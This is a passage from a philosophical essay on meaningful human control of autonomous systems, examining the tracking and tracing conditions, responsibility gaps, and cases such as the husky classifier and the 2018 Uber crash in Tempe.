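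But the analogy with a single mind is imperfect. In ordinary life, the person who responds to reasons also owns the decision. In a socio-technical system, a car might follow a legislator's reasons while an engineer is the person who understands it. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues, 2022) explicitly allows the two conditions to involve different people. The argument that the conditions prevent gaps therefore has to address whether anyone in such a divided system can still fairly be blamed.

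### Tracking and the snow behind the wolf

The word "tracking" comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who used it in 1981 to explain the difference between knowing something and being right by luck. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this difference with a tennis match. A viewer is watching Federer play Nadal in the Wimbledon final. Rain stops play while she is making coffee, and when she returns she unknowingly watches a recording of last year's final, which Federer also won. She sees him win match point and switches off the television. The real match later resumes, and Federer wins it. Her belief that he is the new champion is true, and she has good grounds for it, but it is not knowledge because she is right by luck.

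Nozick proposed that a person knows something only if four conditions hold, which the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophical Explanations* states roughly as follows:

1. It is true.
2. She believes it.
3. If it were not true, she would not believe it.
4. If it were true, she would believe it.

The last two conditions are subjunctive conditionals, which concern what would happen if things were different. The viewer fails the third because, if Federer had lost the real match, she would still have seen the recording and believed that he had won. The fourth adds a requirement even when a belief is already true, namely that she would still hold it if her circumstances changed slightly.

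Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the same test to a classifier (a program that sorts things into categories) that labelled photographs as wolves or huskies. For *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained it on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier answered "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" if there was not, whatever the animal looked like.

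This classifier correctly labels a wolf in the snow. But if the animal were a husky in the same snow, the classifier would still label it "wolf", so it fails the equivalent of Nozick's third condition. If the wolf were on grass, the classifier would label it "husky", so it fails the fourth as well. A test that used only wolves in snow and huskies on grass would give it a perfect score despite both failures.

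Ribeiro and colleagues built the classifier badly on purpose to see whether people would notice. They showed ten of its answers, eight of them correct, to 27 graduate students who had taken at least one machine learning course. Ten students trusted it to work well in the real world, and 12 mentioned the snow as something it might be using. After the researchers showed the students which parts of each picture had influenced the answer, only three trusted the classifier and 25 mentioned the snow.

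The husky classifier illustrates a failure of tracking, but because its fault was deliberate, it is not evidence of how often such failures occur. Another experiment in the same paper shows that one can arise unintentionally. Ribeiro and colleagues used part of a well-known collection of online posts to train a program to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. The program classified 94 per cent of the other posts in the collection correctly, but only 57.3 per cent of web pages on the same two subjects, which is little better than guessing. It had relied partly on clues such as authors' names and message headers. When the researchers removed many of these clues and retrained it, its score fell to 88.6 per cent on the posts but rose to 69 per cent on the web pages. Anyone who chose between the two programs by their scores on the original collection would have picked the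 one that did worse on the web pages.

Every real system makes some errors. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept probabilistic systems, and say people have to set a reasonable threshold of reliability for each purpose. A shop robot, for example, may not need to respond to signs of distress as reliably as a robot that cares for patients.

### Following both facts and reasons

To meet the tracking condition, a system must follow the relevant facts and change its behaviour when those facts, or the human reasons themselves, change. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a military system that reports whether children are present at a target. To track that fact, it must report children when they are there and not report them when they are absent. But a weapon that detected the children correctly and fired anyway would not be tracking the commander's reason to spare them. A weapon that held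 its fire whenever it detected a child, but could not tell children from adults, would also fail to track that reason. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), which discusses people who work with swarms of robots in emergencies, turns this requirement into two practical tasks: deciding which moral reasons are relevant, and fitting sensors that can detect the relevant facts.

The full condition requires a decision-making system to respond "demonstrably and verifiably" to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however many layers of software and devices lie between a person and the final effect. The words "demonstrably and verifiably" add a requirement that Nozick's theory lacks, since on his theory a person can know something without being able to show that her belief tracks the truth. A system that happened to respond to all the right reasons would not meet Santoni de Sio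 and van den Hoven's condition unless somebody could show that it did.

The phrase "relevant in the circumstances" also helps with a weakness that Todd and Tognazzini found in guidance control. They imagine Tony, who recognises other people's pain as a reason not to slap them but inexplicably cannot do so for one person, whom he slaps. Tony responds to reasons well enough in general to have guidance control, but it seems unfair to blame him for failing to act on a reason he could not recognise. One repair they consider is to require that a person be able to recognise the reason actually present. A machine could have a similar blind spot. For instance, it might respond properly to every patient's symptoms except those of people with a rare disease, and good average performance would not show that it tracked the reasons that mattered for them.

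Tracking requires a system's behaviour to vary with people's reasons, which it can do to a greater or lesser degree. Santoni de Sio and colleagues distinguish this from the usual engineering idea of control, in which a person's actions reliably cause the machine's movements. Because tracking does not require anyone to steer the machine, someone who never touches it can be one of its controllers.

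The reasons a system tracks need not be its operator's. They may belong to designers, programmers, legislators or policy-makers, because the definition requires only that they be human. If a driver wants her automated car to exceed the speed limit and it won't, she has less power over it than over an ordinary car. But the car is following the reasons that led the public authorities to set the limit, so it may be under better human control in the sense that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven intend. Whose reasons count, and which ones, is a moral question that the definition leaves open.

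Santoni de Sio and Mecacci clarify that the socio-technical system as a whole must respond to values, and that the people in it can do this. The machine itself therefore does not have to understand values. Designers can also keep a machine out of situations it handles badly. A vehicle that cannot safely interact with cyclists might still meet the tracking condition if it runs in a separate lane.

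Meaningful human control does not guarantee that a system will be used well. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war but uses it in an unlawful attack to gain a military advantage. They say the weapon meets the tracking condition because it follows the commander's own reasons. This fits poorly with a definition based on relevant *moral* reasons. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) reports the philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp's argument that a system must track the reasons people really have, not merely the considerations that move them. The weapon would fail this requirement. The commander would be to blame in either case, so if Veluwenkamp is right, a person can be culpable for what a system does even when it is not under meaningful human control.

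### Tracing, from the drunk driver to the pilot

Philosophers used the idea of tracing long before anyone applied it to machines. In *The Truth about Tracing*, Fischer and Tognazzini (2009) describe a man named Dan who gets drunk at a party, then runs over and kills a pedestrian on his way home. By then his reflexes are too poor for him to avoid her. He is still responsible for her death because he had control when he decided to drink, and his responsibility traces back to that decision. If somebody had secretly drugged his tea instead, responsibility would trace back to that person.

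Besides having control at the earlier time, Dan must have been able to foresee what his drinking might lead to. In *The Trouble with Tracing*, Vargas (2005) argues that many cases that seem suitable for tracing do not meet this requirement. In one of his examples, Jeff deliberately makes himself behave like a jerk at 15 because he thinks girls will like it. Decades later, he is a habitually rude manager who lays off a group of employees cruelly. At 15, he could not have foreseen this. Fischer and Tognazzini reply that he only had to foresee that his new character would lead him to treat some people badly at some point, which a 15-year-old can reasonably foresee.

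The reply matters for technology because designers can almost never predict the particular accident. If they need only foresee the general kind of harm, responsibility can be traced to them far more often. But the kind of harm cannot be described too generally. Every engineer knows that her product might somehow hurt somebody, and knowing this would not help her prevent any particular kind of injury.

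In Dan's case, tracing connects two moments in one person's life. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven had to extend it to outcomes that involve many people and machines. Their example is a pilot whose aircraft has a collision avoidance system. In a split-second emergency, the pilot normally defers to the system. He can override it, and there are rules about when he should, for instance when the pilot of the other aircraft is obviously ignoring her own system. If the equipment does not let him do what he should, he can no longer prevent the collision, much as Dan could no longer stop in time.

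Van den Hoven argued in 1998 that the pilot has a duty to check beforehand whether the system will let him do his duty, or to have somebody else check. He called this a meta-task responsibility, because it concerns the conditions under which a person carries out his other tasks. A pilot who could have checked but did not may be responsible for the collision, even if he was helpless when it happened.

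But no pilot can inspect everything, so he relies on engineers, mechanics, inspectors and administrators. If one of them failed him and the pilot was not at fault, responsibility may trace back to that person. Designers also have a duty to build systems that users can check without undue difficulty. If the nurse on the ward with the learning pumps could not find out how they set a dose, she could not fulfil her duty to check them, and the fault might lie with the designers.

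Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition requires at least one human, among those who design, program, operate or deploy the system, who meets both of these requirements:

1. She "understands or is in the position to understand" what the system can do and what effects its use may have in the world.
2. She also knows, or is in the position to know, that because of those effects and her own role, other people may be justified in responding to her morally, for instance by blaming her.

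Tracing requires at least one person who both understands the system's capabilities and accepts moral responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but do not feel responsible for its use, because they assume that commanders will make the moral decisions. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they have too little training. This creates a responsibility gap because nobody meets both requirements.

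A later method for measuring tracing could miss this problem. Santoni de Sio and colleagues describe a table, devised by the traffic engineer Simeon Calvert and others, to rate the people involved with an automated vehicle on a six-point scale for operational control, human involvement, understanding of the system, and awareness of moral responsibility. For each criterion, the assessor takes the highest rating anyone receives, and the system's final score is the lowest of these four. If the programmers got top marks for understanding and the commanders got top marks for moral awareness, neither group's ignorance would lower the score. To follow the original definition, the assessor would have to combine each person's ratings before comparing people.

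The words "is in the position to understand" make the condition easier to meet. Herbert, the manager who deleted a letter about his software's bias, did not understand the software but was in a position to. The original ownership condition was stricter in this respect, because Fischer and Ravizza required a person to actually hold the relevant beliefs about herself. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven sometimes seem to require this too, as when they say that a weapon may be outside meaningful human control if its commanders do not perceive its actions as their own, however strict their legal duties.

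Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's 2021 version of the tracing condition requires someone to have sufficient knowledge of the system's capabilities and limitations, and sufficient moral awareness of her role as a person whom others may hold responsible. She must also have the "capacity to comply with" that role, which the 2018 definition did not mention.

### The conditions in three hospitals

Suppose three hospitals use software to decide which emergency patients doctors should see first. The doctors and the health authority have agreed that urgency should be the reason for seeing one patient before another, whoever the patients are.

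At St Anne's, the system meets both conditions. Before the hospital adopted the software, testers changed patients' records one detail at a time. Lowering the oxygen reading moved a patient up the list, while changing the postcode had no effect. Nurses can also move a patient up when they notice something the software has no data on, such as confusion that began after a nurse took the patient's pulse. The senior doctor who ran the trial knows that the software misjudges babies, so she has nurses assess them without it. She knows that families may fairly hold her responsible for its mistakes, and she has the authority to switch it off.

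Millbrook's system fails the tracking condition. Most of the urgent patients in its training records had come by ambulance, so the software learned to put ambulance arrivals first. In an ordinary week, its order matches the doctors' judgement nine times out of ten. But when a woman drives in her father, who is having a heart attack, the software makes him wait. It would have sent him straight to a doctor if he had arrived by ambulance with a sprained wrist. The nurses are not allowed to change the order, so they cannot correct the mistake. The system may still meet the tracing condition. If a manager at Millbrook knew about the flaw, accepted that she would have to answer for it, and kept the software to save money, she would be culpable for the father's death.

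Millbrook could correct this error and still fail. Suppose the new version judges urgency accurately but puts patients with quick, minor complaints first, because a manager wants to reduce the average waiting time. The software would then follow the facts and the manager's reason, but not the reason the doctors and the health authority agreed on.

Harwood has the same software as St Anne's but treats only adults, so its system meets the tracking condition. The supplier's engineers know about the problem with babies, but they reasonably assume that every hospital receives their test results and uses them to decide how to use the software. The head of emergency care accepts that she must answer for the software, but the results never reached her, and the supplier advertises the software in its brochure as suitable for all ages. Nobody has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility,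 so tracing fails even though no patient has come to harm. If Harwood began to admit babies, nobody would be prepared to prevent the first mistake.

If the head of emergency care had received the results but not read them, she would have been in a position to understand the software, which is enough for the 2018 definition, but she would lack the knowledge that the 2021 version requires. If she had read them but could not restrict the software without a vote of the hospital's board, which meets once a month, she would meet the 2018 definition in full. Under the 2021 version, she might still lack the capacity to comply with her role, because babies could arrive weeks before the board met.

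## Would meeting both conditions prevent a responsibility gap?

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed tracking and tracing to keep people responsible for what autonomous systems do. They do not set out their reasoning in numbered steps, but for culpability it amounts to this:

1. A culpability gap opens only when nobody involved in a harm had the control and the knowledge that blame requires.
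2. If a system meets the tracking condition, its behaviour depends on the reasons of particular people, so those people have a kind of control over it.
3. If it meets the tracing condition, at least one person understands what it can do and knows that others may blame her for its effects.
4. That person cannot plead ignorance of the system or of her own role.
5. So when a system that meets both conditions causes harm, somebody is fairly open to blame.

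The people whose reasons the system follows (step 2) may not include the person who understands it (step 3). For example, the car follows a legislator's reasons, but only an engineer understands it. Step 5 requires one person to have both control and knowledge, so the argument works only if the person who understands the system also has some power over it, such as the power to change it or keep it off the road.

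A version of the argument about weapons avoids this problem because it concerns one person, the commander who decides to use the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven attribute it to Roorda, who wrote in 2016 about NATO's procedures for choosing targets. If a commander follows the procedures, he uses an autonomous weapon only where it will behave as he intends. If he uses it anywhere else, he has made a conscious decision and is to blame for it. Either way somebody is responsible, even if no human takes part in the attack.

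Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that a commander can control an attack without being close to it in space or time. But they doubt that commanders could follow the procedures properly. Drawing on Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, they list what a general would have to consider beforehand, including whether the weapon can obey the laws of war in that particular place, whether his staff could switch it off at once, and whether the enemy could take control of it. He may be unable to judge these things even if a rule requires him to. Roorda's argument also leaves out the possibility that a weapon will not behave as the commander intends, even when he has excellent grounds for expecting that it will.

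### What the conditions are meant to do for each gap

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci make claims about all four gaps. In one way they are more cautious than the argument above, because they present their proposal as a sketch for later work to develop and accept that some culpability gaps are unavoidable and morally acceptable.

For culpability, they think tracking widens the search for people to blame. To check whether a system tracks the relevant reasons, someone has to identify everyone who designs, regulates or uses it, and work out how far their plans and values shape what it does. After a crash, the list would include the company that wanted to test the car and the officials who allowed it, as well as the person at the wheel. They think tracing makes blame fairer by protecting people who never had a fair chance to avoid the harm. It is also meant to prevent cases where everyone escapes blame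 because no one had both the skill and the motivation to prevent a crash, for example when only the managers had the skill and only the drivers had the motivation.

The map can show who might deserve blame, but not whether they do. The officials' wish to attract business may have helped put the car on the road, but they are to blame only if they knew, or should have known, that it was dangerous.

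Santoni de Sio and Mecacci rely on tracing for moral accountability, and they say it requires the relevant people to understand the system and their part in its decisions. For example, a doctor who answers to her patients must be able and willing to explain a diagnosis she reached with software. But their definition of tracing requires only one suitable person somewhere in the chain of design, development and use. If that person is an engineer at the supplier, the doctor may still be unable to explain the diagnosis to her patient. Tracing helps here only if the person who owes the explanation meets the condition, and the definition does not specify who must meet it.

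Public accountability has the same problem, and it also needs a forum that can question civil servants. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci say that civil servants, not just contractors and technical experts, should remain able and motivated to explain what their agency does. But even if an agency employed an official who understood its benefits software perfectly, a claimant might still have nowhere to take her questions.

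Their claim about active responsibility is the most secure. Mapping whose reasons a system follows can show managers and designers where values conflict and help them recognise a duty to deal with it. Tracing, as they interpret it, also means helping people gain the knowledge, capacity, opportunity and motivation to carry out such duties, which comes close to saying that there should be no gap in active responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven likewise stress that tracing requires people who are able and motivated to prevent accidents, so it is not only a way to find someone to blame after one.

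### Why one person needs both knowledge and responsibility

In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example, programmers know a weapon's limits but commanders overrate it. This shows why tracing requires one person to have both knowledge and a sense of responsibility. Suppose the weapon mistakes tractors for armoured vehicles when there is dust in the air. A commander sends it over farmland in a dry month, and it kills a farmer.

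The commander accepted responsibility for the attack, but he did not know about the tractors. The programmers knew, but they did not choose the place or the month, and they assumed that whoever did would allow for the dust. Together, they had the knowledge and authority to prevent the death. But each person's blame depends on what that person knew and could do, so we cannot combine the programmers' knowledge with the commander's decision and blame one person for both. This division also explains why nobody acted beforehand. The programmers did not think the flight was their business, and the commander saw no reason to cancel it.

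Someone in this story may still have been careless. The programmers are to blame if they could see that the commanders overrated the weapon and said nothing. If the army shortened the training course to save money, whoever decided this may be to blame. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say only that there is "arguably" a responsibility gap. This caution is right because their description does not settle whether each group's mistake was reasonable. There would be a gap if the programmers had described the problem in a manual and had good reason to think that commanders studied it, and the commanders had good reason to think their training covered everything important. Without such excuses, people can be to blame even when tracing fails.

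### The commander who means to break the law

A culprit is much easier to find when a commander launches an unlawful attack with a weapon he knows cannot obey the laws of war. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that such a weapon meets both the tracking and tracing conditions. Suppose the commander sends the same weapon over the same farmland, knowing about the tractors and not caring. The farmer dies as before, but there is no culpability gap because the commander is to blame, having behaved far worse than anyone in the earlier case.

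Closing a responsibility gap is therefore a separate aim from preventing harm. An army that cared only about culpability gaps could accept a commander who knew exactly which civilians his weapon would kill, because he could be blamed for their deaths.

The example also suggests that tracing does more than tracking to ensure that someone is to blame. The commander is to blame whether or not the weapon counts as tracking the relevant moral reasons, because he understood the weapon and chose to use it. Tracking matters more for the farmer's survival, since a weapon that responded to the reasons for sparing him would not have fired.

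### Necessary conditions and sufficient ones

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call tracking and tracing "necessary" conditions of meaningful human control. A system must therefore meet both to be under such control, but meeting both might not be enough. To show that the two conditions prevent responsibility gaps, someone would have to show that they are sufficient for responsibility, meaning that somebody is responsible whenever both are met.

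Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven sometimes reason as if meeting both conditions would prevent a responsibility gap. They treat the unlawful attack as a case in which both conditions hold and the commander is culpable. But the commander also intended the attack and had the authority to call it off, and neither intention nor authority appears in the 2018 conditions.

Defenders could add conditions until no excuse remained, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci moved in this direction in 2021 when they required a "capacity to comply" with one's role. But this risks making the argument true by definition. If a system is under meaningful human control only when somebody meets every condition for blame, then every system under such control has somebody to blame, but designers have learned nothing about how to bring this about. To be useful, the conditions must be ones that a designer or inspector can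 check before anyone comes to harm. Whether those conditions rule out every excuse is then an open question, and several kinds of case suggest that they do not.

Suppose an engineer at the company that makes the learning infusion pumps understands that they may start raising doses too quickly, and knows that families could hold her responsible for her part in the design. She writes to her managers asking them to suspend sales. Her warning never reaches anyone with the power to act, because of a reorganisation that nobody could reasonably have expected to cause trouble. She fully meets the 2018 version of tracing. But she did what she could, so she is not to blame when a patient dies, and her managers can plead ignorance.

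The 2021 version probably excludes this case, since the engineer could not do what her role demanded. Kozlovski also argues that tracing requires more than naming someone as responsible. That person needs suitable training, and the system must make it technologically feasible for them to act. But a stop button would not have helped the engineer if she had no permission to press it. To close this gap, tracing must require authority within the organisation as well as knowledge and equipment.

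A person may also understand a system in general but be unable to foresee a particular harm. Kozlovski notes that the theory is deliberately vague about what "understanding" means. It could mean knowing how a system typically behaves, or having expert knowledge of its inner logic. A person could have either kind of understanding and still be unable to predict which patient a pump will harm.

Suppose careful trials show that 10 in every 100,000 patients die from dosing errors when nurses set the doses, and 2 when the learning pumps do. A hospital director studies the trials and knows the pumps will occasionally fail in ways nobody can predict. She accepts that families may hold her responsible, installs the pumps, and has the authority to withdraw them if the results get worse. The pumps respond to patients' needs more reliably than the nurses did, so it is reasonable to say they meet the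 tracking condition. The director meets the tracing condition. If a patient dies from a rare failure that no reasonable precaution would have prevented, it is hard to say what she did wrong.

This is a counterexample to the numbered argument, because both conditions hold and nobody is culpable. It is a weaker objection to the wider case for meaningful human control. The director can tell the family why she chose the pumps, what she knew about the risk and what she did to reduce it, so there is no gap in accountability. Some philosophers would add that a death from a reasonable risk does not call for blame, so there is no gap in culpability either.

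When many small faults together cause serious harm, the people at fault may deserve too little blame, even in total, to match it. Imagine that a tester of hospital pumps skips one check out of 200, a trainer ends a course an hour early, and a ward manager postpones a software update until Monday. All three understand the pumps, but together their lapses lead to a death. Each deserves a reprimand, but three reprimands seem too little for a death. The tracing condition requires one person who understands the system and her responsibility for it, regardless of how much blame she would deserve.

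Santoni de Sio and Mecacci recognise that legal rules based on individual fault handle such cases badly. They borrow a comparison with pollution from van de Poel and colleagues. Holding individuals legally liable for their share of pollution would probably make no sense, but people can still blame or shame them, and governments can discourage pollution in other ways. Such measures could reduce the number of small faults, but they would not make any one person fully to blame for the result. An organisation could also give someone the job of looking for small faults that might combine. If that person neglected the job, their fault would be larger than any of the lapses they missed.

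### Knowingly using an unpredictable system

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci have a reply to the problem of foreseeability. The commander who knowingly sends an unpredictable weapon on a mission cannot plead ignorance. They think the same is true of a car company manager who puts a vehicle on public roads knowing that nobody can sufficiently predict its behaviour, and of the chair of a road safety agency who lets the manager do it.

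This reply moves the blame from what the machine did to an earlier human decision. It works against Matthias's argument about learning machines because, even if nobody could foresee or control what such a machine did, somebody had enough knowledge and control when deciding to release it.

But the reply works only if the risk was unreasonable. The hospital director also knowingly deployed an unpredictable system, and she did nothing wrong. She differs from a reckless car company manager in how dangerous the system was, how much good it did and what precautions she took. Distinguishing the two cases requires a standard of reasonable risk, which the definitions of tracking and tracing do not include.

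The reply also depends on how much power a person has over the decision. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci concede that blaming technology developers in this way is more controversial, because they have less say in management decisions. The reply also does not apply to a buyer whose supplier convincingly misled her about how predictable a product is, though the supplier would then be to blame. Even where the reply succeeds, philosophers can disagree about whether the person is to blame for the death itself or only for taking the risk.

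### The Uber crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had modified to drive itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Kozlovski mentions that people often discuss the crash as a potential responsibility gap, because several parties might be responsible but none seems to meet the usual conditions of knowledge and control.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact (*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, 2019). The software classified her at various times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing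 the road. Its designers had also not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

With 1.2 seconds left, the software recognised an emergency. To avoid hard stops for false alarms, Uber had programmed it to hold off braking for one second in such situations, without alerting the driver. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The test driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. A television show was streaming on her phone throughout the trip, and she spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving looking down towards where she had put the phone. The NTSB's investigators concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. They named her failure to monitor the road and the car as the probable cause. They also found that Uber had contributed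 by assessing risks poorly, supervising its drivers ineffectively and doing too little about their tendency to become complacent when a car drives itself. The other contributing factors were Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. These findings concern only causes, because the NTSB does not assign blame.

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, which KTNV reported carried at least a year in prison. She pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, as Billeaud and Snow reported in *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal, dates the plea to 28 July 2023 and notes that Uber had quickly settled with Herzberg's family.

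The same article raises the question of whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly in such a situation. Nobody could have responded usefully to an alert a fifth of a second before impact, but Vasquez's job was to watch the road without waiting for one. NTSB investigators calculated that the car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, when an attentive driver would have had Herzberg in view. A driver who braked fully within the next 1.9 seconds could have stopped in time.

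Vasquez comes close to meeting the tracing condition. She had completed a three-week training programme that covered the system's limitations, and she had travelled the route 73 times in automated mode. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against scapegoating drivers when nobody has sufficiently studied or trained their capacity to do the job. The investigators called Vasquez's long distraction a typical effect of complacency about automation. This is a reason to blame her less, but not to excuse her completely, because her attention did not simply drift; she had a show playing on her phone.

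The tracking condition is easier to judge. The car did not respond in time to the morally important fact that a person was in the road, but it did respond to Uber's wish to avoid false alarms. Uber was relying on the driver to deal with emergencies, so the socio-technical system as a whole might still have met the condition if she had been watching. But Uber had removed another safeguard by turning off Volvo's own emergency braking in automated mode, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three.

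The argument about knowingly using an unpredictable system applies to Uber. Its managers needed to foresee only that a pedestrian might cross away from a crosswalk while the driver was looking at a phone, not Herzberg's death in particular. The company had evidence of both dangers. It trained its drivers to expect such pedestrians, and it caught 18 drivers breaking its phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018, even though it rarely checked the videos from inside the cars. In autumn 2017 it nevertheless reduced the crew of each car from two people to one so that it could test more cars. Fortune (2019) reports that other companies, such as General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two.

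This is good evidence against the company, but tracing requires a particular person, and the investigators do not identify a manager who had put all these facts together. Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division or dedicated safety manager, and its head of operations had to do that job too. The engineers who programmed the delay in braking may have assumed that drivers would be attentive, and the drivers' supervisors may not have realised how much the software depended on that attention. If so, both groups were like the programmers and commanders in the weapon example. But Uber's senior managers would struggle to show that their ignorance was reasonable, because they had given nobody the separate job of finding out.

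Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think it fair to attribute some prima facie culpability (blame that stands unless there is a good excuse) to both Uber and the Arizona authorities, who had allowed the tests in order to attract technology companies. The case against Arizona is weaker because its rules did not require companies to apply for permission to test, so officials may not have known about the delay in braking or the smaller crews. But they could have learned more by asking before they let the cars onto public roads.

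The crash therefore probably did not leave a complete culpability gap. Vasquez was partly to blame, and there is a good case for blaming people at Uber, but her prosecution dealt only with her own share. She resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, except that she had done something seriously wrong. The crash cannot confirm that meeting both conditions prevents gaps, because the system did not meet the tracking condition, but it suggests that people can be culpable for harm from a system that is not under meaningful human control.

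Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that Uber and Arizona had a duty to explain their choices to Herzberg's relatives and to the public. The NTSB's investigators gave much of the public explanation, but US law bars anyone from using their report as evidence in a civil suit for damages.

Uber also took on some of the active responsibility it had neglected. It set up a safety department, put two people in each car again and installed a camera system that sounds a chime if the driver looks away for several seconds. When it simulated the crash with newer software, the car began to brake more than four seconds before the original impact and did not hit Herzberg. Arizona did less, and in November 2019, 20 months after Herzberg's death, the NTSB found that the state still had no safety-focused process for approving such tests.

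## Are there any responsibility gaps to prevent?

Some philosophers deny that there are any responsibility gaps for meaningful human control to prevent. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, argue that when an autonomous machine does harm, either nobody deserves blame, and so there is no gap, or people such as its designers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame. They think the real problem is machines that pose too much risk.

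In an imaginary crash, an empty driverless taxi kills a man named Marek after low sun, a wet road and steam from a drain hide him from its sensors for two seconds. In one version, the company was careful. It had tested the taxis far more than the law required, no test had produced this combination of conditions, and the taxis kill far fewer pedestrians per mile than human drivers do. In the other, the company was careless. Its taxis had already failed to detect people through steam three times, and the head of safety had closed the reports unread so that the service could launch on time.

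Hindriks and Veluwenkamp's argument is a dilemma:

1. Either blame is fitting for the harm or it is not.
2. If it is not, the harm is blameless and no blame is missing.
3. If it is, someone behind the machine failed in an earlier duty and is indirectly to blame.
4. So there is never any fitting blame that belongs to nobody.

Marek's death is an accident if the company was careful, but the head of safety is to blame if the company was careless. The third step needs the most defence, because people who believe in responsibility gaps think blame for a death can be warranted even when everyone who built or used the machine has a good excuse.

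### Why people might see gaps where there are none

In *Artificial agents*, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) defend the dilemma by explaining that the opposite view is tempting because people often infer from a terrible outcome that somebody must be to blame. But the person who caused the outcome may have a justification, like someone who breaks a promise to help a friend move house because his mother urgently needs care. They may also have an excuse, such as dizziness or coercion, or be exempt from blame, as young children are. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* gives the example of a driver whose wheel comes off. If she drove responsibly, had the car checked regularly and could not have foreseen the problem, she is not to blame for the damage.

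People may also stop looking for a culprit too soon. The blame can lie with an earlier decision, as it did with the drunk driver Dan, or with another person, such as someone who sabotaged the car. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks distinguish operators, who contribute directly to what a machine or organisation does, from enablers, who make its actions possible. A fully autonomous taxi has no operators, so nobody is directly to blame for a crash. Its enablers are easy to overlook because they are usually far from the scene.

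In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) use the same idea against Sparrow's comparison between autonomous weapons and child soldiers. They point out that Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in central Africa, is clearly responsible for the killings those children carried out. Adults who give weapons to people who are not competent to use them are still responsible, even if those people are nearly competent.

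Veluwenkamp and Hindriks say the third source of confusion is comparing machines with adult humans. Sparrow's example of the bombed soldiers suggests that a machine's act must call for as much blame as a human's would. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply that a machine that cannot respond to moral reasons is more like a young child, and nobody thinks blame is missing when a young child is not blameworthy. They could similarly say that when a death results from several small lapses, three reprimands seem too little only because we imagine one person who did all the harm.

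This reply may not persuade everyone who feels that three reprimands are too little for a death. But they have to explain why the seriousness of a death determines the total amount of blame, when people accept that there may be no one to blame for a fatal accident.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also argue that the very idea of a responsibility gap is incoherent. They define it as a case in which an artificial agent did something for which blame is fitting, but it is impossible to blame any human. Their argument, slightly simplified, is:

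1. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone.
2. If there is a reason to do something, it is possible to do it.
3. So if blame is fitting, it is possible to blame someone.
4. So blame cannot be fitting when it is impossible to blame anyone.

This argument succeeds at most against their own definition. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich defines a gap as a case in which a machine does something and nobody is responsible, although a human who did the same thing would have been. Such a case involves no contradiction. A sceptic can still say that the comparison with a human is misleading, but that is a different argument. A gap is also possible if it consists merely in a harm *seeming* to call for blame. The dilemma is therefore the stronger case against gaps, because answering it requires saying what blame is actually missing.

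The dilemma's weakest point may be how much developers can foresee. *Mele's Digital Zygote* notes that the usual argument for blaming developers of neural networks is that they were negligent, which requires the harm to have been foreseeable. It adds that neural networks seem to undermine foreseeability. This does not refute the dilemma, since harm that nobody could reasonably have foreseen counts as blameless. But as machines become harder to predict, the sceptics may have to classify more deaths as accidents. They could blame people for releasing such machines at all, though that again requires a standard of acceptable risk.

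### How much risk is acceptable?

Simpson and Müller offer a standard they call a tolerance level, which is how reliable a system ought to be, given the cost of building it, its value, the harm it does when it fails, and who suffers that harm. If a bridge collapses because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is to blame. If it collapses because someone drove a seven-ton lorry over a bridge marked for five tons, the driver is to blame. But if it collapses in rain so heavy that it comes once in 300 years, there may be nobody to blame, because a stronger bridge would have used resources that could do more good elsewhere.

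For some products, a single failure cannot show whether the product is reliable enough. Simpson and Müller discuss Mefloquine, a malaria drug that can cause hallucinations. Suppose the drug is acceptable only if at most one patient in 1,000 hallucinates. One patient's hallucinations do not show whether it meets that standard. Likewise, an investigator of Marek's death would have to look at the whole fleet's record to know whether the careful company's taxis were safe enough.

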